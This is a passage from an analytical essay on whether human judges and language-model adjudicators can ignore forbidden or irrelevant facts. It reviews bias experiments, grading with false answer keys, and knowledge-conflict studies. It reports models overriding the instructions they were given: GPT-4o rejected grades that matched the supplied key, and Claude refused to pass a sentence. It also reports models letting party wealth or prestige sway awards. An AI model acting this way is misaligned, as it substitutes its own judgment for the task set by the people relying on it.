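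A different possibility is that a judge with a clear rule can apply it instead of relying on the forbidden fact. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges may have rules of thumb for common searches, such as refusing when the police have little more than a vague claim to have smelled drugs. A judge who applies such a rule doesn't need to estimate what was in the trunk, so a distorted estimate wouldn't affect the ruling. This would explain the otherwise odd combination of results in the 2011 experiments.

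Negligence is a useful comparison because it depends largely on how foreseeable the harm was. A judge has to estimate this, and hindsight distorts the estimate. *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight* reports an experiment in which knowing the outcome biased judges' negligence rulings in a criminal case, though it calls the earlier evidence on professional judges sparse and inconsistent.

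If clear rules help, they have to be rules for the decision the judge must still make after excluding the evidence. The ban on using settlement talks is clear, but it didn't protect the teacher's award, because a judge who obeys it still has no formula for how much to award for an arm. Jones's case depended on whether to believe him and the waitress, and no rule settles that either.

The robbery case fits less well, because deciding whether the remaining evidence proves guilt also takes judgement. The burden of proof may have helped, since the rest of the evidence was thin and a judge in doubt must acquit. In the assault case, the same burden would have made the forbidden testimony harder to set aside, because it gave the judge a reason to doubt. Wistrich and colleagues also suggest that the judges in the robbery case may have known the confession was affecting them and demanded stronger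 proof to compensate. If so, they happened to correct for the confession by about the right amount rather than ignoring it.

None of the seven cases varied the rule while keeping the forbidden fact the same, so the idea that clear rules help remains a hypothesis. The hypothesis also concerns evidence about what happened, whereas Walmart's reputation is closer to a feeling about a litigant. Such feelings seem harder to set aside than evidence. In *Heart Versus Head*, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie (2015) concluded from further experiments that judges can't put feelings about litigants aside.

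### Recusal and dividing the work

A judge who has learned too much can recuse herself (step down from the case). Several judges wrote on the questionnaire that they would do so after hearing Jones's tape, and one added a box labelled "recuse self" and ticked it. American law generally makes recusal easy, with exceptions. Wistrich and colleagues noted in 2005 that Supreme Court justices often invoked a "duty to sit", and that a challenger could remove an agency official from a rule-making decision only by showing that the official had an "unalterably closed mind".

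Recusal also depends on judges noticing their own bias, and they may be no better at that than jurors. Justice Antonin Scalia went duck hunting with Vice President Dick Cheney shortly before the Supreme Court heard a case against Cheney. Scalia refused to recuse himself, arguing that the suit concerned Cheney's official actions, not his personal conduct. He was claiming, in effect, that he could set aside what he knew of Cheney as a friend when deciding the case. Wistrich and colleagues suggest that judges should perhaps recuse themselves even when they don't feel influenced.

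They prefer to keep the judge who decides the case from ever learning the forbidden fact. One judge could handle settlement talks and evidence disputes while another decided the case, and the two could swap roles in the next case. Some federal courts already leave preliminary work to magistrate judges, who assist the district judges. A jury trial also divides the work, because the judge can examine disputed evidence while the jury is out of the room.

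The drawback is that two people have to learn the same case. The Southern District of New York made the opposite change and had one judge handle each case throughout. A bar committee credited that change with cutting the district's backlog of civil cases by nearly 40% in three years.

Clear rules about admissibility can also reduce judges' exposure to evidence they would have to ignore. If old convictions are admissible whenever they are relevant enough, a lawyer has good reason to show them to the judge and argue that they qualify. A flat ban gives the lawyer less reason to try.

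For awards with no natural price, the researchers recommend schedules of typical amounts, which would give judges a better starting number. A guideline can also limit the harm when judges fail to disregard evidence. The drug defendant's disclosures added about eight months to the average sentence he received, but the guideline range ended at 97 months if the judge refused the prosecutors' request, whereas granting it would have meant at least 151 months.

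### What a model could copy

A tribunal that uses a language model can divide the work far more easily than a court can. Suppose Tarnby had emailed Walmart an offer to settle for $30,000, and the email ended up among the exhibits. The tribunal could run one session of the model to rule on what is admissible and prepare a file containing only that evidence, then start a fresh session to decide the case from that file. Reading a document doesn't change the model's weights, so the second session would have no information about the offer unless the surrounding software passed it on, whereas a human judge who had read the offer could not forget it so completely.

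To prepare the clean file, the first session would have to remove the email and any other mention of the figure. Walmart's written argument might say, for example, that "even Tarnby thought $30,000 was fair". Any note explaining the removal shouldn't reveal the figure either.

A tribunal could copy the guidelines too. If the contract fixed a deduction of $2,000 for each day of delay, the model would only have to decide how many of the nine days were Tarnby's fault. Its judgement could then affect at most $18,000 of the disputed $80,000, whatever it thought of Walmart. The contract in the chairs case is vague and sets no such limit.

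Starting a fresh session does not remove pretrained knowledge, because both sessions run on the same weights. The second session has no record of the $30,000 offer, but it starts with the same impression of Walmart as the first, as will any later session.

Recusal wouldn't help much either. A court can usually reassign a case to a judge who has never met the parties. A tribunal could similarly hand the case to another company's model, but it would struggle to find a capable language model that wasn't trained on text about Walmart.

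## Language models deciding court cases with irrelevant facts in the file

Since recusal is little help, a tribunal needs to know whether a model can disregard what it already knows about a party. Most experiments on model judges test an easier task, ignoring an irrelevant fact in the case file. Researchers add the fact, change it in some runs, and compare the verdicts.

### A war crimes appeal

Posner and Saran borrowed the most careful of these experiments from Spamann and Klöhn, who had given 31 US federal judges an hour to decide an appeal. A trial court had convicted an army chief of aiding and abetting war crimes because he had supported an allied force that committed them. The question on appeal was whether the prosecution had to prove "specific direction", meaning that he aimed his support at the crimes themselves.

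Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant independently, which produced four versions of the case. Half of the judges read a precedent holding that specific direction was unnecessary, which favoured upholding the conviction. The other half read one holding that it was necessary, which favoured reversal. The defendant was either Ante Horvat, who deeply regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission, or Borislav Vuković, who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. A defendant's conduct after a war shouldn't affect a ruling on whether he aided crimes during it, although Posner and Saran concede that a judge might take remorse as a clue to his intent.

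Spamann and Klöhn later gave the same case to 91 students. Posner and Saran gave each version to GPT-4o 25 times. The percentages below, calculated from the differences they report, show how often each group upheld the conviction.

| Precedent favours | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upholding | Sympathetic | 40% | 91% | 100% |
| Upholding | Unsympathetic | 100% | 92% | 96% |
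| Reversing | Sympathetic | 83% | 60% | 80% |
| Reversing | Unsympathetic | 88% | 61% | 72% |

GPT-4o upheld 98% of convictions when the precedent favoured doing so and 76% when it didn't. It upheld 90% of the sympathetic defendant's convictions and 84% of the unsympathetic one's. That difference could easily be chance, and it is the opposite of what sympathy would produce. The students behaved similarly. The judges did not significantly follow precedent, but they upheld the unsympathetic defendant's convictions significantly more often.

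The evidence about the judges is weaker than that contrast suggests. Nearly all of their sympathy effect comes from the first two rows, and with 31 judges in four groups, each row covers only about eight. The judges also upheld Horvat's conviction twice as often when the precedent was against it, which makes no sense under any theory of judging. Posner and Saran suspect the small sample is the cause. In a second case they describe, about which state's law should govern damages for a car accident, neither the law nor sympathy influenced the 61 judges. Language models given the same case mostly followed the law and again ignored sympathy.

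GPT-4o upheld most convictions in every version, so a slight bias towards the sympathetic defendant might not have changed many verdicts. A score, such as a percentage of $80,000, would reveal smaller effects than a choice between upholding and reversing.

Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o learned the "official story" of judging, in which judges only apply rules, from the enormous number of texts that contain it. They don't think this makes it a better judge than the humans, because the students followed the official story too, and few people would want students as judges. On this point, though, Tarnby and Walmart might well prefer to have students decide their cases. If the explanation is right, GPT-4o may never have been inclined to favour Horvat, and so may have had nothing to set aside.

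### Different instructions and newer models

Posner and Saran also tried to make GPT-4o behave more like the judges. They told it to consider how sympathetic the defendant was, because real judges often do. It still treated the two men alike, and in its reasons it often mentioned Horvat's work for reconciliation but dismissed it. However, precedent no longer affected its decisions. A tribunal that tells a model to ignore a party's reputation likewise risks changing how much weight the model gives to something else.

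Only one new prompt produced a sympathy effect. When Posner and Saran asked GPT-4o to judge, as a legal scholar, whether the trial court had been right, it agreed with the sympathetic defendant's conviction more often than the unsympathetic defendant's. They count this as a step towards human behaviour, though by their own description the judges' bias ran in the opposite direction. They had tried about half a dozen approaches by then, so one surprising result could be due to chance. Neither GPT-4o nor the judges ever cited sympathy as a reason for their decisions.

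The first version of the paper, in January 2025, called its subject "a formalist judge, not a human judge". The published version adds six newer models, each run at two settings of "temperature", which controls how random the output is. The results became less tidy:

| Model | Effect of sympathy |
|---|---|
| o4-mini | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reversed at one setting, none at the other |
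| GPT-4.1 | Present at one setting, none at the other |
| Llama 4 Scout | Present at both settings |

Posner and Saran suggest that the newer models responded to cues that were missing from GPT-4o's input. GPT-4o could not process the whole trial judgment, so it used summaries of the judgment and the precedent. But this explanation conflicts with their description of the materials. The details about remorse appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

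In the same study, when the precedent favoured upholding the conviction, the newer models almost always upheld it, whoever the defendant was. Sympathy mattered mainly when the precedent favoured reversal, which conflicted with the models' general tendency to uphold. Similarly, pretrial publicity affected jurors most when the evidence was moderately strong. A model that ignores irrelevant facts in an easy case may not ignore them in a close one like the chairs dispute.

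### Public opinion in labour disputes

Xie, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, found much larger effects from a different kind of irrelevant material. They took 10,000 Chinese judgments in labour disputes, removed the outcome, the judge's reasoning and the names, and asked five models how much the employer should pay. They then asked again after adding public opinion statistics compiled from 309,642 comments on the video platform Douyin. For each of five topics, such as pay or the quality of employers, the statistics gave the number of comments, the share that were negative and two measures of how actively people had responded.

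The table shows how far the average award exceeded what the court had really ordered.

| Model | Without public opinion | With public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| farui-plus | 85% | 287% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 82% | 165% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52% | 78% |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 126% | 146% |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 40% | 48% |

All five models became more generous to workers, but the size of the change is doubtful. The overall figures are plain averages across nine groups of occupations, and one group accounts for most of farui-plus's increase. In elementary occupations, which include cleaners and labourers, its awards went from 37% above the courts' to 1,568% above. Without that group, its average excess would have risen only from 91% to 127%. For service and sales workers, farui-plus moved closer to the courts once it had the public opinion data, from 416% too high to 66% too high. These percentages can become very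 large when the real award is small, so a few cases may account for the extremes.

The two prompts also differed in more than the statistics. The first asked the model to act as a judge and decide strictly according to labour law. Xie and colleagues say that in the second, the opinion statistics replaced the original judicial context, so part of the increase could come from losing that context. Supplying five sets of statistics with a case also implies, to some extent, that the model should use them. A third run, with the statistics and an instruction to disregard them, would have shown how much of the effect such an instruction can remove.

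### Details about the parties

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest audit of party details in *LLMs on Trial*. They changed one detail at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, such as the defendant's sex or wealth, or whether the trial was broadcast online. This produced 177,100 versions of the facts, covering 65 kinds of detail. They excluded cases where the detail mattered legally, as a defendant's occupation does in a bribery case. Sixteen models then proposed sentences. Fifteen of the models ran at a temperature of zero, which makes the output as predictable as possible.

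On average, changing a detail changed the sentence in more than 15% of cases. Some of those changes must be noise, even at a temperature of zero, so Hu and colleagues also tested whether each detail moved sentences consistently in one direction. With 96 comparisons per model, a few will look significant by chance, but 14 of the 15 models had more significant results than chance could explain. The defendant's wealth had a significant effect in 10 of 13 models, but the victim's age did in only one model. These counts show that the biases are common, but they don't measure how large each one is.

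When the defendant's sex affected sentencing, women generally received lighter sentences, and when household registration did, rural defendants tended to receive heavier ones. Earlier research had found both patterns in human courts. Models whose sentences were closer to the real ones also tended to show more biases, perhaps because they had learned the courts' habits along with the law. The average model still missed the real sentence by 65 months. Newer and larger models were not significantly less biased.

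A company's prestige had a bigger effect in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026). Liu gave five models an employment discrimination case adapted from one against Goldman Sachs, and changed only whether the employer was an ordinary company or a prestigious one. Each result is an average of up to ten runs.

| Model | Ordinary company pays | Prestigious company pays | Ratio |
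|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5 Thinking | $13.9m | $21.8m | 1.57 |
| ChatGPT 5 Instant | $12.5m | $24.8m | 1.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | $8.5m | $17.2m | 2.02 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | $11.9m | $25.1m | 2.11 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $24.3m | $74.5m | about 3 |

Liu compares these ratios with a human benchmark of 3, taken from a study of real cases. Most of the models look better than that, but the averages are not very reliable, since Gemini's individual awards ranged from $20 million to $325 million. Part of the difference may be legitimate, because a prestigious company is probably rich and American courts can consider a defendant's wealth when they award punitive damages. The result should still concern Walmart, because its wealth has nothing to do with who caused a nine-day delay.

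Liu's other tests found smaller effects. DeepSeek gave a doctor who stole from patients about a year longer in prison than a receptionist who did the same. Three other models gave the doctor anywhere from three months less to two months more than the receptionist, and Claude refused to pass sentence. People in an earlier experiment had given the high-status defendant about eight months longer.

### Simulated jurors

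Two further studies asked models to act as jurors. The first, *Large language models (LLMs) as jurors* (2025), used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 to repeat a mock jury experiment about sexual assault, and collected 2,304 responses. Like the human participants, the models judged White defendants more harshly than Black ones. They also rated guilt as more likely when the complainant had reported sooner, whereas the delay had little effect on people's judgments. On average, the models put the probability of guilt at 64%, compared with 59% for people, but they convicted in only 21% of cases, compared with 49% for people. When a model convicts this rarely, a defendant's race could change its estimate of guilt without changing its verdict.

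*When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) introduced a far larger test, JuryBench. GPT-5.4 wrote its 500 invented, deliberately controversial criminal cases, and a practising lawyer checked them. Each case has two alternative defendants, one who fits a common stereotype and one who defies it. Twenty models decided the cases with and without a statement from the defendant, while playing 12 jurors whose politics ranged from very conservative to very liberal. Wu scored the resulting 432,000 decisions from 0 for not guilty to 15 for the gravest crime.

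The defendant's statement left the severity of the verdict unchanged 68% to 86% of the time, depending on the model. Fifteen of the 20 models gave harsher verdicts on average when the statement was included. The effect ranged from 0.55 points more lenient, for Gemini 3 Flash, to 0.59 points harsher, for Qwen3. Some simulated jurors treated an expression of remorse as an admission.

In most models, a statement helped the defendant more when their background suited the juror's politics, and no model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. This match mattered more than how emotional or remorseful the statement was. One GPT-5 mini juror began by sympathising "as a mother" with the defendant's fear for her baby.

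That is roughly what Wu asked for, since a model told to be a particular mother with particular politics is following the prompt when it sympathises as she might. JuryBench could help a lawyer rehearse a speech, but it provides little evidence of how a model behaves when told to be neutral. A defendant's statement is also something a jury is supposed to consider, unlike Horvat's seat on a commission.

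### Knowledge that is not in the file

In nearly all of these experiments, the prompt supplied the irrelevant fact, which makes it easier to disregard. Horvat's work for reconciliation is described in specific sentences, which a model can mention and dismiss, as GPT-4o did. Nothing in the chairs file describes Walmart's reputation, so the model has no sentence to dismiss. Ignoring sympathetic facts in the prompt therefore doesn't show that a model can ignore what it learned in pretraining.

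The two kinds of influence overlap, because a fact in the file often affects the decision only through what the model has learned to associate with it. Hu and colleagues found that the level of the court was among the details that most often biased sentences. Higher courts usually hear more serious cases, and a model trained on judgments may have learned that pattern and applied it even when the facts of the case hadn't changed.

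One of Liu's tests depended more directly on pretrained knowledge. An expert witness from either Yale or Ohio State testified that a defendant was mentally fit to stand trial, and the models rated the likelihood of a death sentence on a ten-point scale. Ratings were 0.1 to 0.6 points higher with the Ohio State expert than with the Yale expert, compared with a difference of 1.5 points in research on people. The university's name alone was enough to indicate its prestige. But the witness was not a party, and an expert's credentials can be a fair reason to trust the testimony.

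Researchers who study legal decisions usually try to keep pretrained knowledge out of their tests. For *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme tested models on 500 real appeals and found that the models often changed their answers to the same legal question. They had OpenAI's o1 summarise each case and change the names of people and organisations, because models had almost certainly seen the published opinions. Xie and colleagues also removed names. Both choices suited the researchers' aims but ruled out any comparison between a real name and a placeholder.

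Posner and Saran checked whether GPT-4o recognised their materials by asking it which academic paper had used them, and it couldn't identify the paper. They don't report asking which real case the materials were based on. The real appeals chamber overturned the conviction, but GPT-4o upheld it in 87 of 100 runs, so it doesn't seem to have been copying the outcome.

There is some evidence of the opposite fault, relying too much on the file. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri et al., 2026) found that models tend to accept false legal authorities in the prompt even when these conflict with what the models have learned, and that larger models do so more. A model that defers to the file this readily might also let it override a party's reputation. But the finding may not apply to the emails about the hinge, because they don't contradict anything the model has learned about Walmart.

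### Musk v. Altman

The closest thing to an experiment with famous parties is an informal one by the newsletter Softcoded, on a case in which the developer of one of the models was a defendant. Elon Musk had sued OpenAI, which he co-founded, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, claiming that the company had betrayed its original mission by adding a for-profit arm. The human jurors almost certainly knew of the parties too. According to Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Jurors ‘Rose Up to the Plate,’ Judge Seats Nine*, protesters against both men gathered outside the courthouse, and prospective jurors voiced mostly negative or neutral opinions.

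For *All Rise, Part 2*, Softcoded gave the trial materials to five models, four of them from companies connected to the dispute. OpenAI makes GPT, and Musk's company xAI makes Grok. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with OpenAI. Google makes Gemini, and Musk has said that OpenAI began as a counterweight to Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The fifth model was Trinity-mini, a small model from Arcee, which had no obvious stake. Each model acted as a juror twice, once after a brief reminder of who had made it and once without one. Softcoded ran both versions after Musk's testimony and again near the end of the trial.

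The four large models, including Grok, found for Altman both times, and Trinity-mini found for Musk. In the second round, the reminder made no meaningful difference to GPT or Gemini. Claude gave 13 separate verdicts and proposed about $44 million in damages for Musk. Its verdict on one fraud claim was slightly more favorable to him without the reminder. Grok changed most. Without the reminder, it sided with Musk on several points, such as whether OpenAI owed a duty to its donors, but with it, Grok rejected those points and was more confident. Softcoded raises the possibility that Grok may have overcorrected for its connection to Musk, but notes that the difference may be noise.

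Each condition was run only once, so noise is a good guess. Softcoded nevertheless concludes that the results disprove its theory that bias would enter into the models' verdicts. The results can't disprove it, because the names of Musk, Altman and OpenAI stayed in the file throughout, and even the models that received no reminder could use everything they had learned about the parties. GPT may well have known without being told that OpenAI made it. The large models' agreement could mean that Altman had the better case, or that all four had learned from similar coverage of a long public feud.

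The real verdict doesn't settle this. PBS's *Jury throws out Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late, and that the judge dismissed the case. That finding left open whether OpenAI had broken an enforceable promise, which was the main ground on which the large models had rejected his claims.

Hiding the names in *Musk v. Altman* would achieve little, because any recent model could probably identify the parties from the facts. A better test would use an invented, ordinary dispute, such as the one over the chairs, and vary whether the buyer is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or an invented company. Models from all three developers would judge every version, with and without an instruction to ignore what they know. If GPT treated OpenAI more favourably than Claude and Gemini did, but all three treated the invented company equally well, that would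 suggest that GPT favours its own developer. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

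## Graders given an answer key that contradicts what they believe

Exam grading is a simpler way to test whether a model can ignore its pretrained knowledge. The grader only has to check whether a student's answer matches the key, even if the key is wrong. If it makes more mistakes with a wrong key than with a correct one, its pretrained knowledge is probably the cause. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen language models this task after replacing the correct answers in the key with false ones.

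### How the test works

The questions came from four public collections: NQ-Open (general knowledge), SciQ (science), PopQA (mostly "who" questions) and FreshQA (facts that may change over time). For each question, Lee and colleagues had the original answer and a false one. GPT-4o then wrote a student answer to match each.

One question asked who Mowgli's main enemy is in *The Jungle Book*. The original key said Shere Khan, the tiger, and the false key said Bing Russell, an American actor. Two keys and two student answers make four pairings:

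| Key | Student's answer | Right grade |
|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct |

Lee and colleagues calculated accuracy separately for the original keys and the false keys:

**Accuracy with a key** = number of right grades ÷ (2 × number of questions)

**Gap** = accuracy with the original key − accuracy with the false key

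The formula contains a 2 because the grader marks two student answers for each question.

A grader that ignored the key and relied on its own knowledge would score 100% with the original key. With the false key, it would accept Shere Khan and reject Bing Russell. Both grades would be wrong, so it would score 0%, a gap of 100 points. A grader that rejected both answers would score 50% with the false key, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a grader followed the key half the time.

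### Results on science questions

In the harsher version of the test, the false key was an answer to another question in the same collection. It was the right type of answer, such as a person or a number, but usually absurd. The first two columns below give accuracy on the science questions, and the last two break down the results with the false key.

| Grader | Original key | False key | Accepted answers that matched the false key | Rejected the true answer |
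|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% | 36.2% | 30.3% | 42.1% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% | 49.8% | 14.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 99.1% | 54.7% | 18.3% | 91.2% |
| Qwen-3-4B, thinking | 98.3% | 58.3% | 92.7% | 24.0% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% | 49.3% | 14.7% | 83.9% |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 99.0% | 85.2% | 94.4% | 74.6% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% | 95.3% | 98.8% | 91.8% |

When the answer key was false, GPT-4o rejected most of the true answers, as the key required, but it also rejected most of the answers that matched the key. In effect, an answer had to agree with both the key and GPT-4o's own knowledge to be accepted. Llama-3.3-70B relied more on its own knowledge and seems to have accepted more than half of the true answers, even though the key contradicted them.

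GPT-4o's pattern would be a problem in a dispute. Suppose Tarnby can prove something unlikely, such as that Walmart's buyer approved the late delivery by text message at three in the morning. An adjudicator that also requires the evidence to fit its own expectations might reject the claim, and Tarnby would have no way of knowing which expectations it had failed to overcome.

The graders did better with false answers that sounded reasonable. GPT-5 wrote these, and Lee and colleagues kept only the ones that none of the thirteen graders believed. For instance, the original answer was that Iceland is made up of a series of volcanoes, and the false answer replaced volcanoes with glaciers. GPT-4o's accuracy on science questions fell from 99.1% to 77.1% in this version, and Llama-3.3-70B's fell from 92.0% to 78.8%.

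The failure was worse when the false answer was a famous person's name. Lee and colleagues took false answers from PopQA, using the names of the 50 people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages and the 50 with the least-viewed. In one key, Dwayne Johnson was listed as the actor who played the Elephant Man. On both collections with enough questions about people, every grader had a larger gap with the famous names. A model has presumably learned enough about Johnson to be sure that he wasn't in the film, but can't be as sure about an obscure person. This suggests that when the file contradicts something a model has learned, the model would find it harder to stick to the file if it concerns Walmart than if it concerns Tarnby.

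The gap was small for facts that change quickly. This is reassuring because, in practice, an answer key is most likely to contradict a grader's beliefs when the key is newer than the grader's training data.

Lee and colleagues also tested keys that matched the grader's own beliefs. For questions on which the grader disagreed with the original key, they made the grader's answer the new key. The gap almost disappeared. They conclude that graders can follow the procedure and fail only when the key conflicts with what they know.

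That conclusion needs a qualification, because on these questions the *original* key contradicted the grader. If every contradiction caused failures, accuracy should have been lower with the original key, making the gap negative. A gap near zero suggests that graders can follow a key they disagree with when they are unsure of their own answer, as they may well be on questions they get wrong.

### Whether better models still fail

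Lee and colleagues argue that greater capability does not fix the problem, and their evidence supports this for model size. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the gap on science questions with absurd keys grew from 42 points at 7 billion weights to 49 at 32 billion and 58 at 72 billion. Larger models usually know more science, so they may have firmer beliefs that conflict with the key.

But the false keys barely affected GPT-5, whose gap was at most 2.8 points on any of the four collections, with either kind of false answer. It made a few mistakes even with the correct key, so some of its mistakes with the false key probably had nothing to do with the swap. GPT-5 is an exception to Lee and colleagues' statement that all the graders' accuracy dropped substantially.

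The Qwen-3 results suggest part of the reason. Developers train "thinking" models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Thinking helped a lot only in the larger model. Qwen-3-30B's gap on science questions fell from 49 points to 14 with thinking, while the much smaller Qwen-3-4B's fell only from 44 to 40. The smaller model's mistakes also changed direction. Without thinking, it rejected most answers that matched the false key. With thinking, it accepted nearly all of those but also seems to have accepted about three-quarters of the true answers, which were wrong according to the key. However, the thinking and ordinary versions are separate releases and may differ in other ways.

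Thinking also helps with the related problem of revising an earlier conclusion when new evidence contradicts it. *DERELAB* (2026) tested models on this and found a significant bias towards the earlier conclusion in 17 of 19 combinations of model and type of reasoning. Qwen3-32B showed less of this bias when it used extended thinking.

The claim about capability therefore holds for larger models of the same kind, but not for the most capable grader in the experiment. Lee and colleagues tested no model newer than GPT-5, and today's leading models are unlikely to do much worse on the same task.

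### What instructions achieve

The standard prompt included an instruction to compare each answer with the key, but no warning that the key might seem wrong. Lee and colleagues tried four changes to this prompt on GPT-4o. The table shows the gap in percentage points, so lower is better.

| Prompt | Science, absurd key | Science, plausible key | PopQA, absurd key | PopQA, plausible key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
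| Standard | 48.7 | 22.0 | 27.1 | 10.9 |
| "ONLY" the key counts | 34.1 | 20.2 | 18.5 | 10.4 |
| Examples of grading by a false key | 49.2 | 26.6 | 25.9 | 12.4 |
| Reason before grading | 66.2 | 17.8 | 15.7 | 2.3 |
| Reason several times and take a majority vote | 65.4 | 11.8 | 16.7 | 2.0 |

The direct instruction explicitly warned GPT-4o that the key "may differ from your own knowledge" and told it not to use outside knowledge to override the key. By the formula for the share removed, the instruction removed 30% of the effect on science questions with absurd keys and 8% with plausible ones. Across all four collections, it removed 30% to 40% with absurd keys and 5% to 14% with plausible ones.

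Asking GPT-4o to reason first removed 79% of the gap on PopQA with plausible keys, but made the gap about a third larger on science questions with absurd keys. The Mowgli question shows how reasoning can make grading worse. GPT-4o noted that the key was incorrect and that the student had repeated the mistake, then marked the student down because the answer should have been Shere Khan. Lee and colleagues read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right grade into a wrong one, and in all of them the model openly overrode the key in this way. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models asked to check a logical argument step by step often ended up defending whichever conclusion was believable.

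These failures are at least visible, since a court reviewing GPT-4o's reasons on the Mowgli question would see at once that it had ignored the key. If Walmart's reputation affected an AI adjudicator's decision on a close question, the reasons might not show it.

GPT-4o's behaviour is also somewhat reasonable. A human teaching assistant whose key said "Bing Russell" would assume it was a mistake and ask the teacher, which GPT-4o could not do. Kassin and Sommers's mock jurors likewise used a forbidden confession when they had reason to think it was true. Lee and colleagues answer that a grader's job is to apply the key it receives, however odd. When GPT-4o was given the direct instruction, it was also warned that the key might differ from what it had learned in training, so it had less excuse for assuming a misprint.

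The problem seems to be rare with ordinary keys. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reports a check of 30 grades by Gemini-2.5-Flash that found one error. The question was "The cat in the hat boy and girl?", and the key was the name of an actor in the 2003 film. The student answered that the two characters have no names, and Gemini used its own knowledge to accept this despite the key.

### Documents that contradict a model

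A knowledge conflict is a disagreement between the prompt and what a model learned in pretraining. Researchers have mostly studied it by showing a model a document with a false statement and asking a question about it.

The early results seemed to contradict each other. In 2021, Longpre and colleagues replaced names in passages with wrong ones, and models kept to the answer they had learned about 47% of the time. In 2023, Jian Xie and colleagues used fluent passages written to support the false answer, and models followed the passage about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that the quality of the passages explains the difference. If a passage describes one person's life under another person's name, the details still point to the original answer. This is plausible, but Jeripity Venkata did not test it by varying the quality of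 the documents, and the models had also changed between the two studies.

The same work proposes that the main influence on a model's answer depends on the situation. When the model simply reads a document and answers, the document's persuasiveness matters most. When the model has already given its own answer, how well it knows the fact matters most. When the prompt specifies which source to use, that instruction matters most. Jeripity Venkata tested five models with one-sentence documents, using 450 questions for the first two situations and 100 for the third. The table shows how often each model gave the document's false answer.

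| Model | Document alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 100% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 100% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 100% | 71% |

The models resisted the false answer more when they had already given their own, especially on well-known subjects. After answering, GPT-5.5 switched to the false answer on 95% of questions about obscure subjects but only 71% of questions about famous ones. Telling GPT-5.5 what it had said earlier had almost no effect, and it resisted only when its earlier answer appeared as its own turn in the conversation. This is another reason for a tribunal to use a fresh session for the final decision, rather than one where the model has already given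 its view of the case.

The strong results in the fourth column are only limited evidence that a model can decide on the file alone. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the 450 questions correctly, and DeepSeek V3 only 40%, so on many questions the models had no firm knowledge to set aside. The task was also very easy, because the model only had to repeat a name from the sentence it had just read.

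### Task Matters

In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) ran a harder test and got a worse result. They asked each model the same question in several ways and kept only the questions on which it consistently accepted one answer and rejected the other. Then they gave the model a passage that agreed with its belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. For a model that believes a boulder made the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos, a plausible contradiction would be that Mars's gravity made them, and an absurd one would be that a dance party did.

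The models were told to rely only on the passage, but every one did worse when the passage contradicted its outside knowledge. GPT-5.2 dropped the most, scoring about 31 percentage points lower with the absurd passages than with passages consistent with its knowledge. Models that only had to copy out the relevant sentence did about as well with the absurd passages as with the others, so the absurd passages were not simply harder to read.

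This seems to conflict with Jeripity Venkata's perfect scores. The most likely explanation is that Sun and colleagues chose beliefs the models held firmly and made them do more with the passage, which was longer and often didn't state the answer in the words of the multiple-choice options. The copying result could also explain why GPT-5 graded so well, since checking whether two answers match is closer to copying than to interpreting a passage. An arbitrator's work is much closer to interpretation. The experiments also used different models, so none of this is certain.

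Sun and colleagues also gave the opposite instruction, telling the models to ignore the passage and answer from their own knowledge. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its knowledge, 71.8% when the passage was absurd, and only 33.7% when it was wrong but plausible. So the model had trouble ignoring the passage as well as its own knowledge.

In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, by contrast, GPT-5.5 rarely followed the document when told to use its own knowledge. It may have helped that the prompt warned that the document might contain errors, whereas Sun and colleagues just told GPT-5.2 to ignore it. Mock jurors also found it easier to disregard a recording when the judge said it was barely audible. A tribunal could similarly tell the model why its impression of Walmart is poor evidence, for example because newspapers report disputes and not routine payments. None of these experiments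 tested a reason of that kind.

Making the instruction more forceful is less promising. Sun and colleagues compared "try to" with "MUST strictly and exclusively" on two small models. The forceful version raised Mistral-7B's average score from 46% to 49%, but lowered OLMo2-7B's from 45% to 31%. When the models were supposed to rely on the passage, repeating it several times worked better, and was about as effective as adding a careful explanation of why it was right. With an adjudicator, though, a party could then gain an advantage by repeating itself.

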